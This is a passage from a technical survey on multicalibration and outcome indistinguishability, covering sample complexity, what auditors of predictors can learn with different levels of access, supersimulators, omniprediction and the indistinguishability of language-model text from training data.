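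In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, Collina and colleagues (2026) determined how many records the best possible method needs, up to logarithmic factors. They require that, for every group, the ECE within the group times the group's share of the population be at most ε. Plain calibration takes about ε⁻² records, because one can predict the overall average for everyone, and estimating that average takes about ε⁻² records. Multicalibration takes about ε⁻³. The 2018 algorithm took about ε⁻⁷, after conversion to the same measure of error.

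If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, ε⁻² is still enough. For example, ten groups divide the population into at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, and predicting the average outcome in each cell meets the requirement for all ten groups. The extra factor of 1/ε appears once the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, even as slowly as a power of log(1/ε).

To prove that ε⁻³ records are necessary, Collina and colleagues construct a world with about 1/ε equally common kinds of cases, ordered by increasing true probability. For each kind, a hidden bit shifts the probability slightly, by about ε. The groups are few, but combinations of them approximate every cut of this ordering into a lower and an upper part. For any prediction v, one of these cuts separates the cases whose true probability is below v from those where it is above, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel in every group.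 A multicalibrated predictor must therefore be close to the truth for most kinds, which means its predictions reveal most of the hidden bits. Learning each bit takes about 1/ε² records of that kind, and there are about 1/ε bits, so the predictor needs about ε⁻³ records in total.

The algorithm that matches this rate goes through the records one at a time. Before seeing each outcome, it chooses a prediction rule, giving the most weight to the tests violated most on earlier records. This makes each record a fair check of the rule, so the algorithm doesn't need fresh batches. At the end it averages all the rules.

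### Random and fixed predictions

The average of many rules is a random predictor, which draws a new prediction for each query. Two identical patients could get different scores, and an auditor who repeats a query could get a different answer. Collina and colleagues asked whether the ε⁻³ rate requires this randomness. Two months later, Noarov and Roth (2026) showed in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that fixed predictions can achieve the same rate. The best earlier such method needed about ε⁻⁶ records.

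Drawing a random predictor's predictions once and keeping them works if no case comes up twice, because then nobody could tell the difference. Noarov and Roth show how this fails when cases recur. Suppose there are two equally common cases, one that always has outcome 0 and one that always has outcome 1. For the first case, a random predictor gives 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. For the second, it gives 2/3 two thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, because the outcome is 1 a third of the time when it gives 1/3 and two thirds of the time when it gives 2/3. But fixing either value for each case makes the expected calibration error (ECE) at least 1/6, whichever values are chosen.

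For a very common case, one can estimate the average outcome and predict that. With an ε of 0.01 and the target number of records, this works for cases that make up at least about 1% of the population. Keeping a random draw is safe only for cases rarer than about one in a million. For cases in between, Noarov and Roth compute a confidence interval for each case's average outcome and allow only predictions near that interval. More common cases have narrower intervals, so the random draw matters less for them.

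### Why fine predictions cost more than many groups

For a collection of |G| groups, Noarov and Roth need about (1/ε + log|G|)/ε² records. For a finite class A of tests, they need about log|A|/ε², which is the same result. As the last section showed, the ECE is the largest total one can get by giving each predicted value's gap a plus or minus sign. Each choice of signs is a separate test, so with K predicted values, |G| groups correspond to |G| · 2ᴷ tests, whose logarithm is log|G| + 0.7K. K has to be about 1/ε, because with coarser values the rounding alone could use up the tolerance. Substituting these into log|A|/ε² gives the bound for groups, up to a constant factor.

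At an ε of 0.01, each group stands for about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, tests. Going from one group to a million adds only 14 to the 100 in the formula, which brings the total to about 1.1 million records. Most of those records are needed to make the predictions this fine.

An auditor could instead test each slice of each group separately. A million groups with 100 values each make 100 million slices, and the natural logarithm of that is about 18, so about 180,000 records would be enough. But this check is useless for small slices. As the last section explained, a slice that holds 1% of the population passes however wrong its predictions are.

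Predicting several linked quantities requires even more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that forecasts the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay, where skewness captures the occasional very long stay. Some of these quantities, such as variance, can't be multicalibrated alone. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, one whose outcome is always 1 and one whose outcome is always 2. The variance within each group is 0, so calibration within each group requires a prediction of 0. But the variance over the whole population is ¼, so calibration over the population requires a prediction of ¼. Predicting the mean as well resolves the conflict, because the groups have different means and calibration then checks them separately.

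Lu and colleagues prove that about ε^−(k+2) records are necessary and sufficient for k such quantities, each defined relative to the ones before it. There are about (1/ε)ᵏ combinations of predicted values, and each requires about ε⁻² records. The table ignores constants and, except in the second row, logarithms.

| Goal | Records | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Passing a million listed tests | log\|A\|/ε² | 140,000 |
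| Multicalibration | ε⁻³ | 1 million |
| Multicalibration for a quantile and the average loss beyond it | ε⁻⁴ | 100 million |
| Multicalibration for mean, variance and skewness | ε⁻⁵ | 10 billion |
| Plain yes-or-no multicalibration with the 2018 algorithm | ε⁻⁷ | 100 trillion |

A hospital network might have a million records. No one has 100 trillion, which is more than 10,000 for every person alive.

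### When the class is too large to list

The algorithm of Noarov and Roth goes through the groups one by one, which is impossible for a class like the 3¹⁰⁰ groups above. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studies algorithms that can access the class only through a search routine. The algorithm submits cases with positive or negative weights, and the routine returns the function in the class with the largest weighted sum. This approach treats agnostic learning as solved and isolates what else multicalibration requires. The size of the class is measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

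With such a routine, about d/ε³ records are enough, compared with ε⁻³ + d/ε² for an algorithm that can list the class. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.01, that is 10 billion records instead of about 100 million. When d is at least about 1/ε, no algorithm that makes a reasonable number of calls to the routine can do better. The proof uses classes in which a few revealing functions are mixed in with a huge number of random ones, so the routine never has to return a revealing one. Classes used in practice may be easier.

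Okoroafor also considers a regulator who wants to measure the multicalibration error of a predictor that someone else trained. For some classes of functions, even approximating this error is NP-hard, although the search routine itself runs in linear time. The regulator has to find the worst combination of a function and a choice of signs, and for a predictor with m values, trying every choice of signs takes 2ᵐ calls to the routine. The proof shows that a fast method would also solve the well-known hard problem of dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them.

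A learner can avoid this problem because it chooses its own predictions. It enforces the condition for a small fixed set of sign choices, strictly enough to rule out violations for all the others. So for some classes, producing a multicalibrated predictor is easier than computing how far a given predictor is from being multicalibrated. By contrast, auditing the subgroup-fairness conditions that Kearns and colleagues studied in 2018 is exactly as hard as weak agnostic learning.

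The regulator can instead use swap multicalibration, which allows a different function for each predicted value, so the search splits into separate problems and 2m calls are enough. This requires more records, about md/ε² instead of (d + m)/ε². The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error and can be m times as large, so a small swap error is good evidence for the predictor, but a large one is harder to interpret.

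### The same mathematics in complexity theory

The 2009 multiaccurate predictors from the last section come from a theorem by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024) restates it. For any function g with values between 0 and 1, however hard it is to compute, and any class of functions f, there is a function h that is multiaccurate for the class, with g in place of p\*. A small circuit can compute h with about 1/ε² calls to functions in the class, which correspond to the rounds of the loop. Complexity theorists mostly needed to know that h exists, but fairness researchers had to find it from records, so they also care how much computation and how many records that takes.

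The result is called the regularity lemma, after Szemerédi's theorem that any large graph resembles a limited number of random pieces. Cryptographers use a version of it to bound the damage from leaks. Suppose an attacker who knows x also obtains a few bits of related secret information, perhaps by measuring a device's power use. Jetchev and Pietrzak's leakage simulation lemma of 2014 shows that an efficient program, given only x, can produce fake bits that no efficient test can distinguish from the leaked ones. The attacker could have run this program instead, so a short leak adds little to what an efficient attack can achieve. The regularity lemma is the case of a single leaked bit.

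Multicalibration has since improved some of the older theorems, including Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma. If every efficient program gets a yes-or-no function wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs, then by the best form of the lemma, some set containing a fraction 2δ of all inputs is so hard that efficient programs do barely better on it than a coin toss. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan use multicalibration to divide the inputs of any function into about 1/ε pieces, on each of which the function looks like a coin with a fixed bias. If the answer is yes for 30% of a piece, those inputs and an equal number of no inputs form a hard set covering 60% of the piece, because tests in the class can't tell the two groups apart. This result doesn't assume that the function is hard, and adding that assumption gives the original lemma.

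A 2008 proof divided the inputs in a similar way, but the complexity of its division grew exponentially in 1/ε. The multicalibration algorithm both splits and merges pieces, which keeps the complexity polynomial. The same method strengthens the dense model theorem, a version of which Green and Tao used to prove that the primes contain evenly spaced sequences of any length.

It also applies to pseudoentropy, which measures how random something looks to an efficient observer. Vadhan and Zheng showed that data look random to such observers to the extent that efficient programs fail to predict them, and used this to simplify the construction of pseudorandom generators from one-way functions. Multicalibration gives a shorter proof, but it needs exponential resources when outcomes have many possible values, as the last section described. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and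 Pseudoentropy* shows that the main results need only multiaccuracy and a limited form of calibration, which require polynomial resources.

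## How much does it matter what the auditor may see?

The medical board that audits a survival program has to decide how much access to request from the developer. It has four options, and Dwork and colleagues define a version of outcome indistinguishability (OI) for each. The versions differ only in what a test receives besides a patient's file x and a real or simulated outcome.

1. With outcomes only, the test receives nothing else. The predictions reach the board only through the simulated outcomes, so someone who holds the predictions has to toss the coins.
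2. With sample access, the test also receives p(x), the prediction for the patient in the file. The board can now toss the coins itself, and it can check whether patients with a prediction of 70% survive 70% of the time.
3. With oracle access, the test may query the program about any patient, real or invented. It may choose each query in light of the file and the earlier answers, for instance by changing the patient's age and comparing the two predictions.
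4. With code access, the test receives the full text of the program.

Each version is at least as strict as the one before, because a test that sees the prediction can ignore it, a test with query access can obtain p(x) with a single query, and a test that has the code can run it to answer its own queries, if the class allows enough time. The first two versions are multiaccuracy and multicalibration in another form, so only the effect of queries and code is new here.

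Queries make the board's tests stronger only if the queries can depend on the patient. Suppose the board may query the program as much as it likes on Monday, then loses access and keeps only a page of notes. On Tuesday it receives patients' files, outcomes and predictions. Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack, after an intruder who uses a colleague's decryption machine over lunch, before the message of interest arrives. Dwork and colleagues prove that Monday's queries add nothing to sample access if the class of tests contains all circuits up to a given size, because the class already includes a circuit with the notes built in, whatever they contain. The proof shows only that such a circuit exists, so a real board might still need Monday's queries to find out what to write in the notes.

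### What it costs to pass

The audit-and-correct loop from the last section works at every level of access, but at very different costs.

With sample access, each correction adds two copies of the test that the predictor failed, one run with outcome 1 and one with outcome 0. Both copies may use the current prediction for the patient, which the predictor has already computed. If tests have at most s logic gates, each round adds about 3s gates, including some for arithmetic, which leads to the total of about s/ε² given in the last section.

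With oracle access, correcting the predictor requires running a test that itself queries the predictor. Dwork and colleagues avoid circularity by letting the test query the current version, p_t, where t is the number of rounds completed. Since p_t is a complete program, it can answer any query. If a test T distinguishes p_t from Nature while querying p_t, then c(x) = T(x, 1) − T(x, 0) is a fixed function, and shifting the predictions along it brings them closer to Nature's probabilities, by the same calculation as before. The next version, p_{t+1}, contains frozen copies of p_t to answer the queries that this correction involves.

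In the next round T queries p_{t+1} instead, so it may behave differently and may even catch the new version. Every correction still reduces the distance to the same target, so the limit on the number of corrections holds. The loop stops when no test that queries the current version catches it, which is what the definition requires.

The frozen copies make the predictor grow quickly. A test may query p_t on q different patients, so each of its two copies needs q copies of p_t, and the new version needs one more to make the old prediction. Each round therefore multiplies the size by about 2q + 1, for a total of s · q^O(1/ε²). At an ε of 0.1, the loop makes at most 25 corrections, and the bound on the predictor's size is about 75 times the size of the tests with sample access, compared with more than 10³³ times with ten queries.

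With code access, a test may do more work the longer the program is, and the bound depends on how much more. If the work grows only like the square root of the program's length, a predictor of size about s/ε⁴ is enough. If a test has time to run the program q times, the bound is somewhat larger than the one for q queries. If the work may grow like some fixed power of the program's length, each round raises the predictor's size to a fixed power, and after about 1/ε² rounds the size is doubly exponential in 1/ε². So code access alone doesn't make the bound large, but giving tests time to analyze the whole program at length does. Even these tests have limits, so passing them doesn't rule out a deliberately hidden flaw.

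| Access | What a test receives besides x and the outcome | Predictor size that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Nothing | s/ε² |
| Sample | p(x) | s/ε² |
| Oracle | Answers to q queries | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code, with polynomial work | The program's text | s^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated Nature is. They are upper bounds, though, so a better construction might produce smaller predictors. For oracle access, Dwork and colleagues show that some worlds require a large predictor.

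### A chain of harder and harder problems

Their proof describes a setting in which a test that needs little computation can check a computation that needs much more, because the predictor does most of the computing. There are m equally common kinds of cases. For a case x of kind j, the outcome is f_j(x), where f_j is a deterministic yes-or-no function, and the functions f₁, f₂, …, f_m are increasingly hard to compute. The class contains one test for each kind, which outputs 0 on all other kinds.

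The test for kind 1 computes f₁(x), which is easy, and outputs 1 if the outcome matches it. Real outcomes always match, so to pass, the predictor's simulated outcomes must almost always match too. Its predictions for kind 1 must therefore be close to f₁(x).

The test for kind 2 can't compute f₂(x) from scratch in the time it has, but it can compute it from several values of f₁. It gets these by querying the predictor about cases of kind 1 and rounding the answers to 0 or 1. If the predictor is right about kind 1, the test gets the correct value of f₂(x), so the predictor must also be right about kind 2 to pass. The test for kind 3 uses the predictor's answers on kind 2 in the same way, and so on up to kind m. A predictor that passes all m tests must therefore be able to compute f_m, although each test takes far less time than computing f_m requires.

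This argument has a gap, because a predictor can pass and still make some mistakes. At a tolerance of 1/(100m), its rounded answers for kind 1 are right in at least 98% of cases, but the test for kind 2 might query the other 2%. The functions must therefore also allow the value at any particular case to be recovered from values at random cases, even if some of those are wrong. The test queries random cases, repeats the calculation several times and takes a majority vote. This corrects the errors at every step, so they don't accumulate, and the predictor has to be right in at least 94% of cases of every kind to pass.

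Counting cliques gives such a chain. A clique is a set of points in a network with a link between every two of them, and the chain starts with cliques of three points, or triangles. One can count the cliques of size j by taking each point in turn, keeping only its neighbors and the links among them, and counting the cliques of size j − 1 there. The sum includes every clique of size j once for each of its j points, so dividing by j gives their number. In a network of five points that are all linked, each point has four neighbors, which form four triangles. The sum is 5 × 4 = 20, and dividing by 4 gives five cliques of size four, one for each point that can be left out.

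For a network of n points, the test needs n counts from the level below and takes about n³ steps. Goldreich and Rothblum showed in 2018 how to recover the count for any network from counts for random ones. The counts are whole numbers but the outcomes have to be yes or no, so each case also specifies a random selection of the count's binary digits. The outcome is 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1s.

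The result depends on the unproved assumption that counting cliques of size k takes at least n^(αk) steps for some constant α > 0, even for randomized algorithms. There is good reason to believe this, because an algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than k would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Under the assumption, no predictor that runs much faster than n^(αk) passes the tests at a tolerance of 1/(100k).

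Under a stronger conjecture, that the fastest known counting methods are essentially the best possible, counting cliques of size 30 in a network of n points takes at least about n²⁰ steps. For networks of 1,000 points, ignoring constants and logarithms, each test takes 10⁹ steps, but a predictor that passes them all takes at least about 10⁶⁰. If the tests had only sample access, a predictor with about 10¹⁶ gates could pass every test of up to 10⁹ gates at the same tolerance of 1/3,000. Assuming that counting large cliques also requires large circuits, this predictor is too small to count them, so it fails at least one of the query tests.

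The exponent in the lower bound grows like 1/ε and the exponent in the construction like 1/ε², so exactly how much computation it takes to pass query tests remains open. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version of the lower bound from a milder assumption, that fast randomized algorithms can't solve every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory. In that version, the tolerance has to shrink as the cases get longer, and Nature's outcomes may take exponential time to compute.

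In cryptography, an object that imitates another well enough to pass all tests of a given size usually needs to be only moderately larger than the tests. Here, some worlds are too hard for any feasible predictor to imitate, even against tests that take little computation. A predictor that fails an audit with queries at a very small tolerance may therefore be as good as any the developer could have built.

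### Is this an argument for query access?

American courts use risk scores, and there is a political debate about how outsiders should check them. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should "at the very least have query access." If the assumption about cliques is right, their theorem supports the claim that, for the same amount of computing, tests that can query a predictor can catch some predictors that pass every test that can't.

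But a real audit would not necessarily find more. The clique world is built so that each answer helps to check a harder one, and nobody has shown that survival or reoffending works this way. Whoever wrote the tests also knew this chain of answers in advance, whereas a real auditor would have to discover it. The queries in the proof are also a substitute for computing time, because an auditor who could run 10⁶⁰ steps would catch the same predictor from samples alone, by counting the cliques.

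A more practical argument for queries comes from outside OI. Suppose the board wants to know whether the program's advice changes when only the patient's recorded race changes. OI doesn't cover this, since a test that ignores the outcome outputs 1 equally often in both worlds, so its advantage is always 0. It is still a reasonable question about the program, but random samples can hardly answer it. If files contain 100 yes-or-no attributes and all combinations are equally common, the board would have to look at about 10¹⁵ patients before it was likely to find two who differ only in that attribute. With queries, the board can change the entry and run the program again. If the program's yes-or-no advice for the two versions of a file is as unrelated as two coin tosses, ten such pairs reveal the problem with a probability of 99.9%.

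Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, describe more generally what an efficient test can learn from a few samples. They consider a test that sees the values of an unknown yes-or-no function, such as a program's decisions, on a fixed number of random inputs. Any property that such a test can check efficiently is nearly equivalent to one determined by the function's averages on a limited number of parts, into which the inputs can be divided efficiently. Approval rates in different groups fit this description, but whether the program treats two versions of the same file alike does not, because it depends on how individual decisions compare.

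### Predictors that fool larger tests

The constructions for outcomes only and for sample access produce predictors that are larger than the tests they pass. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that a predictor can also pass every test up to a size far greater than its own; such a predictor is called a supersimulator. An auditor with only outcomes therefore may not be safe, even with much more computing power than the predictor.

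The constant prediction of 0.5 in the earlier cipher example is a supersimulator. Dwork and Tankala show that every Nature has one. For any power k and tolerance ε, there is a size s such that some predictor of size at most s passes all tests of size up to sᵏ. The size s depends on Nature, but it always lies between n, the number of bits in a case, and n^(k^O(1/ε²)).

The reason is that the correction loop also works when the tests grow with the predictor. The loop starts with a small predictor and searches all tests up to the k-th power of its size. If the predictor fails one, the loop corrects it, which makes it larger, then searches again with tests up to the k-th power of the new size. The loop still makes at most about 1/ε² corrections, so at some size the search finds nothing. Dwork and Tankala point out that the 2020 theorem on code access already implied this, since tests that do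 polynomial work on a program's text can be much larger than the program.

Dwork and Tankala's result is consistent with earlier results that seemed to rule it out. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan showed in 2009 that for any size s there is a Nature that no predictor of size s comes close to, but that a circuit only about n times larger can compute. Used as a test, that circuit catches every predictor of size s. But Trevisan and colleagues fix the size first and then choose a Nature to defeat it, whereas Dwork and Tankala fix Nature first and then look for a suitable size. The 2009 Nature also has a supersimulator, which is the larger circuit itself. Similarly, in the clique world, only a predictor that can count large cliques qualifies as a supersimulator at a tolerance of 1/3,000.

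An auditor who relies on outcomes alone may therefore find nothing, even with extra computing power. The tests in the theorem receive only the case and the outcome, but they are so much larger than the predictor that its entire program fits inside them. They can compute its predictions, answer their own queries and analyze its code. A supersimulator still passes them, though it may be far from Nature's probabilities. If no program of polynomial size approximates those probabilities, then neither does the supersimulator, even if it passes every test of size up to s¹⁰⁰.

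The theorem has little direct bearing on practice, though. With k = 100 and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala guarantee only that s is at most n^(10³⁰⁰), a bound that is polynomial in n but too large to be useful. Building the predictor would also require a search through all tests of size sᵏ. At this tolerance, a predictor can pass even if a test has an advantage of up to 0.1, which an auditor could easily notice in a few hundred records. At sizes other than the right one, a larger test may well catch the predictor.

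Dwork and Tankala mention a related result from 2024 about neural networks. A network with the smallest squared error of all networks of its size is multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes. The intuition is similar. If a somewhat larger network could correct a violation, it would have noticeably lower error, and the error can only drop that much a limited number of times as the size grows.

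## What does passing the tests give people who use the predictions?

### Acting on calibrated predictions

Most people who look at a forecast have a decision to make. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day gives a loss of 0.1, going without one on a rainy day gives a loss of 0.9, and the other two combinations give no loss. If the chance of rain is v, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − v) with the umbrella and 0.9 × v without it, so carrying it is better whenever v is above 0.1.

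If the forecasts are calibrated, someone who follows this rule has exactly the average cost that the forecasts imply. It rains on a fraction v of the days with a forecast of v, so the formulas above give the actual average cost for every v. The rule picks the action with the lower average cost at each v, so no other way of turning the same forecasts into decisions does better. Gopalan and Hu prove this for every decision problem, and they also prove the converse, that only calibrated forecasts have this property for all decision problems.

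A calibrated forecast can still imply a high cost. Suppose it rains on 20% of days. A forecaster who says 20% every day is calibrated, and the user always carries an umbrella, at an average cost of 0.08 a day. A second calibrated forecaster says 2% on half of the days and 38% on the others. The user leaves the umbrella at home on the 2% days, which costs an average of 0.018 a day, and carries it on the 38% days, which costs 0.062. The overall average is 0.04 a day, half the cost with the first forecaster.

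When forecasts are somewhat miscalibrated, the expected calibration error (ECE) bounds how much users can lose by trusting them. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, trusting the forecasts adds at most 2 × ECE to the average loss, compared with the best possible use of them, and for some decision it adds at least ECE². With an ECE of 0.1, the worst-affected user therefore loses an extra 0.01 to 0.2. The extra loss is near the top of this range if the forecast is always 50% but it rains on 60% of days, because someone who bets against rain wins 40% of the time instead of 60%. It is near the bottom if the forecasts take many different values and are all 0.1 too high. A user who acts whenever the forecast is above a single threshold then makes the wrong choice only on the few days when it is just above.

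A small smooth calibration error gives no such protection. Suppose a forecaster gives a 51% chance of rain on every dry day and a 49% chance on every rainy day. The smooth error is only about 0.005, but anyone who bets on the likelier outcome loses every time.

### One predictor for many decisions

The same medical prediction can inform several decisions. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) compares advising a daily aspirin with recommending cardiac catheterization, which carries very different risks. Machine learning usually starts from one loss function, which measures how bad each action is under each outcome, and trains a rule to minimize it. That rule may be of little use for another loss. In one of the paper's examples, each case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and outcome 1 has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). Someone who should act when the probability is above 50% needs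 to know whether x₁ is larger than x₂. Knowing this often doesn't settle whether 9x₁ is larger than x₂, which someone who should act above 10% needs to know.

An omnipredictor serves all these users at once. It is defined relative to a family of loss functions and a class of rival rules, each of which maps a case directly to an action. For any loss in the family, a user can treat the predictions as true probabilities and take the action with the lowest expected loss, without further data. The user's average loss must then be at most ε above that of the best rival, even if that rival was trained for that loss alone.

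Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues proved that a predictor multicalibrated for a class of functions is an omnipredictor against that class for every convex loss that changes gradually with the action. (A loss is convex if the loss at the midpoint between two actions is never more than the average of their losses.) The guarantee also holds against weighted sums of functions in the class. It can fail for non-convex losses, or against yes-or-no rules made by applying a threshold to such functions. The result was surprising because researchers had designed multicalibration for fairness, and its definition doesn't involve losses.

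Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, gave a more direct explanation. Let ℓ(y, t) be the loss from action t when the outcome is y, let k(v) be the best action when outcome 1 has probability v, and let c be a rival rule. Consider the test

u(x, y) = ℓ(y, c(x)) − ℓ(y, k(p(x))),

which measures how much worse the rival does than the user. (Its output is a number instead of 0 or 1, but a test can output 1 with a probability that rises with this number.) In the simulated world, p(x) is the true probability, so no action beats k(p(x)) and the average of u is at least 0. If the average differs by at most ε between the two worlds, it is at least −ε in the real one. The user's real loss is then at most ε above the rival's, as omniprediction requires. A predictor that passes all these tests, one for each loss and rival, satisfies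 loss outcome indistinguishability, or loss OI.

To pass, it is enough that the rival's loss and the user's loss each have about the same average in both worlds. Since y is 0 or 1, the loss ℓ(y, t) equals ℓ(0, t) plus y times ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t). The rival's average loss therefore differs between the worlds by

E[ (ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x))) · (y − p(x)) ].

Multiaccuracy, with weights computed from the rival's actions, requires this quantity to be small. In the umbrella example, the weight is −0.1 on days when the rival carries an umbrella and 0.9 on other days. The same formula holds for the user's own loss, with k(p(x)) in place of c(x). Those weights depend only on the prediction, so calibration is enough to keep the quantity small.

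Calibrated multiaccuracy combines multiaccuracy with calibration over the whole population, and is weaker than multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group. For the losses used in linear and logistic regression, the multiaccuracy only has to hold for the rival class itself. The same is true for every bounded loss if the rivals give only yes-or-no answers. The best algorithm that Gopalan, Hu and colleagues knew for calibrated multiaccuracy searches for a failed test about 1/σ² times, where σ is the edge over guessing that the search guarantees. For multicalibration with error α, the number of searches was about 1/(α²σ⁴). If α and σ are both 0.1, calibrated multiaccuracy takes 100 searches and multicalibration takes a million, ignoring constants. Omniprediction also takes fewer records than multicalibration, about ε⁻² instead of ε⁻³.

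### Useful predictions that are wrong on average

Omniprediction alone requires even less. Casacuberta and colleagues showed in October 2026 that an omnipredictor need not be right on average, which is a weaker condition than calibration or multiaccuracy. In their example, each case is a string of random bits, and the outcome is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1s. A single bit gives no information about the outcome, so a constant prediction of 0.5 is an omnipredictor against rivals that use only one bit. If we raise the prediction to 1 for every case with outcome 1 and leave the others at 0.5, users can't do worse, because every changed prediction now matches the outcome. But the average prediction is then 0.75, although only half of all cases have outcome 1.

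In general, an omnipredictor remains an omnipredictor if each of its predictions is moved any part of the way toward the true probability, even by different amounts for different cases. The reason is easiest to see when the user chooses between two actions. A prediction leads to the wrong action only if the user's threshold for switching actions lies between the prediction and the true probability, and moving the prediction closer leaves fewer such thresholds.

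This matters to anyone who uses the predictions to plan as well as to choose actions. A hospital that relied on the predictor with an average of 0.75 would prepare for 50% more cases than it got, even though its decisions about individual patients would be at least as good as any rival's.

Loss OI rules this out under mild conditions. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that loss OI is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy if the rivals include every constant action and some action has the same loss whatever happens. Under squared error, for instance, always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 for either outcome. When this action is the rival, its loss is the same in both worlds, so any difference the test detects comes from the user's own loss. If the tolerance is α, the user's real loss is therefore within α of the loss the predictions imply, and every other rival's real loss is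 within 2α of its implied loss. When no action has a fixed loss, one can measure losses relative to a particular action, such as leaving the umbrella at home.

### Predictions for a different population

A hospital may want to use its own records to estimate how patients would fare elsewhere. The usual method, propensity score reweighting, gives more weight to records from the kinds of patients who are more common in the new population. This requires a separate statistical model for each population. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, showed that a single multiaccurate predictor can replace all of these models.

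Let w(x) be how many times more common case x is in the new population than in the old one. If the same x has the same outcome probability in both, then

E_new[ y − p(x) ] = E_old[ w(x) · (y − p(x)) ].

The left-hand side is the hospital's error when it estimates the new population's average outcome by averaging its predictions over the new patients' files. The right-hand side is a multiaccuracy violation on the old population with weight w. If the class of weights contains w, multiaccuracy keeps this error small, and nobody has to know the new population when training the predictor.

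Suppose 20% of the old hospital's patients are over 65, and 80% of the new one's are. Then w is 4 for older patients and 0.25 for the rest. Multiaccuracy with error 0.01 for weights of at most 1 allows an error of up to 0.04 for weights of up to 4, so the estimate for the new hospital is off by at most four percentage points. If the class contains only an approximation c to w, the error can grow by the average of |w − c| over the old population. Reweighting with c has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues therefore call a predictor universally adaptable if, for every new population, its error is at most slightly larger than that of the best reweighting from a stated class.

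The equation no longer holds if patients with the same file have a different risk in the new hospital, perhaps because it has a better treatment, or because its patients smoke more and the files don't record smoking. The method also fails for kinds of patients who never appear in the old records, since no finite weight can make up for their absence. And it covers only the average over the new hospital's patients, so predictions for older and younger patients there could be wrong in opposite directions. To cover a particular group there, the class must also contain the function that equals w inside the group and 0 outside it.

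*HappyMap* (2023) extends the idea to measures of uncertainty, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) extends it to estimates of how much a treatment helps different people. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), experiments published in 2022 and 2025 found that multicalibrated predictors did about as well as reweighting and often better, both overall and within groups.

### Predictions that change outcomes

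Some predictions change the outcome they predict, as when a doctor treats a patient because the predicted risk is high. Suppose a patient's risk is 40% without treatment and 20% with it, and doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. Any prediction above 30% leads to treatment, so the real risk is 20%. Any prediction of 30% or lower leads to no treatment, so the real risk is 40%. No prediction is therefore correct. If doctors instead raised the dose gradually with the predicted risk, and the real risk fell gradually from 40% to 20%, some prediction in between would be correct.

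There can also be several correct predictions. Suppose a bank charges borrowers more if it expects more of them to default, and the higher payments cause defaults. If it predicts 10%, it charges little and 10% default, but if it predicts 30%, it charges more and 30% default. Both predictions are calibrated, and comparing them with the outcomes can't show that the first one is better for the borrowers.

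The argument for omniprediction also fails, because it calculates a rival's loss from the recorded outcomes, which might have been different if the rival had chosen a different action. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues note that in 2022 Kim and Perdomo extended loss OI to this setting, known as performative prediction. In the hospital example, a fair comparison would need a prediction for each possible treatment, and learning these generally requires records of similar patients who received different treatments.

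### Text that passes for training data

Language models also make predictions, assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Training minimizes the next-token loss, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model writes by drawing one token at a time from its own probabilities. Small errors could build up, so it isn't obvious why a model trained to predict single tokens should write coherent paragraphs.

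Cao and Vempala (2025) prove an indistinguishability theorem in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. A test receives the beginning of a document from the training distribution and the next k tokens, which are either the real ones or the model's continuation. Its advantage is the difference between the probabilities that it outputs 1 in the two cases, averaged over all positions in the document. The theorem concerns recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a working memory of fixed size. For most network sizes in a large enough range, the network with the lowest next-token loss among networks of that size passes every test up to a given size and running time.

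To find a suitable size, one picks a size at random from the range, trains a network, and then trains a slightly larger one. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k), the first network passes all the tests with tolerance ε. Otherwise one tries the next size. Two networks are enough with a probability of at least 90%. The network's size is about k²(s + k)/ε⁴, where s is the size of the largest test. It doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

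The proof resembles the audit-and-correct loop. Suppose a test outputs 1 more often on the model's continuations than on real text, with advantage δ. The correction multiplies the probabilities of the continuations on which the test outputs 1 by e^(−δ), then rescales all the probabilities. This lowers the next-token loss by at least δ²/(4k). A slightly larger network can compute both the test and the correction, so if no such network has a loss lower by at least ε²/(4k), no test has an advantage above ε. This holds even if nobody runs the tests or knows what they are. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, ε²/(4k) is 0.00025, and the loss can fall by that much only a limited number of times before it reaches 0.

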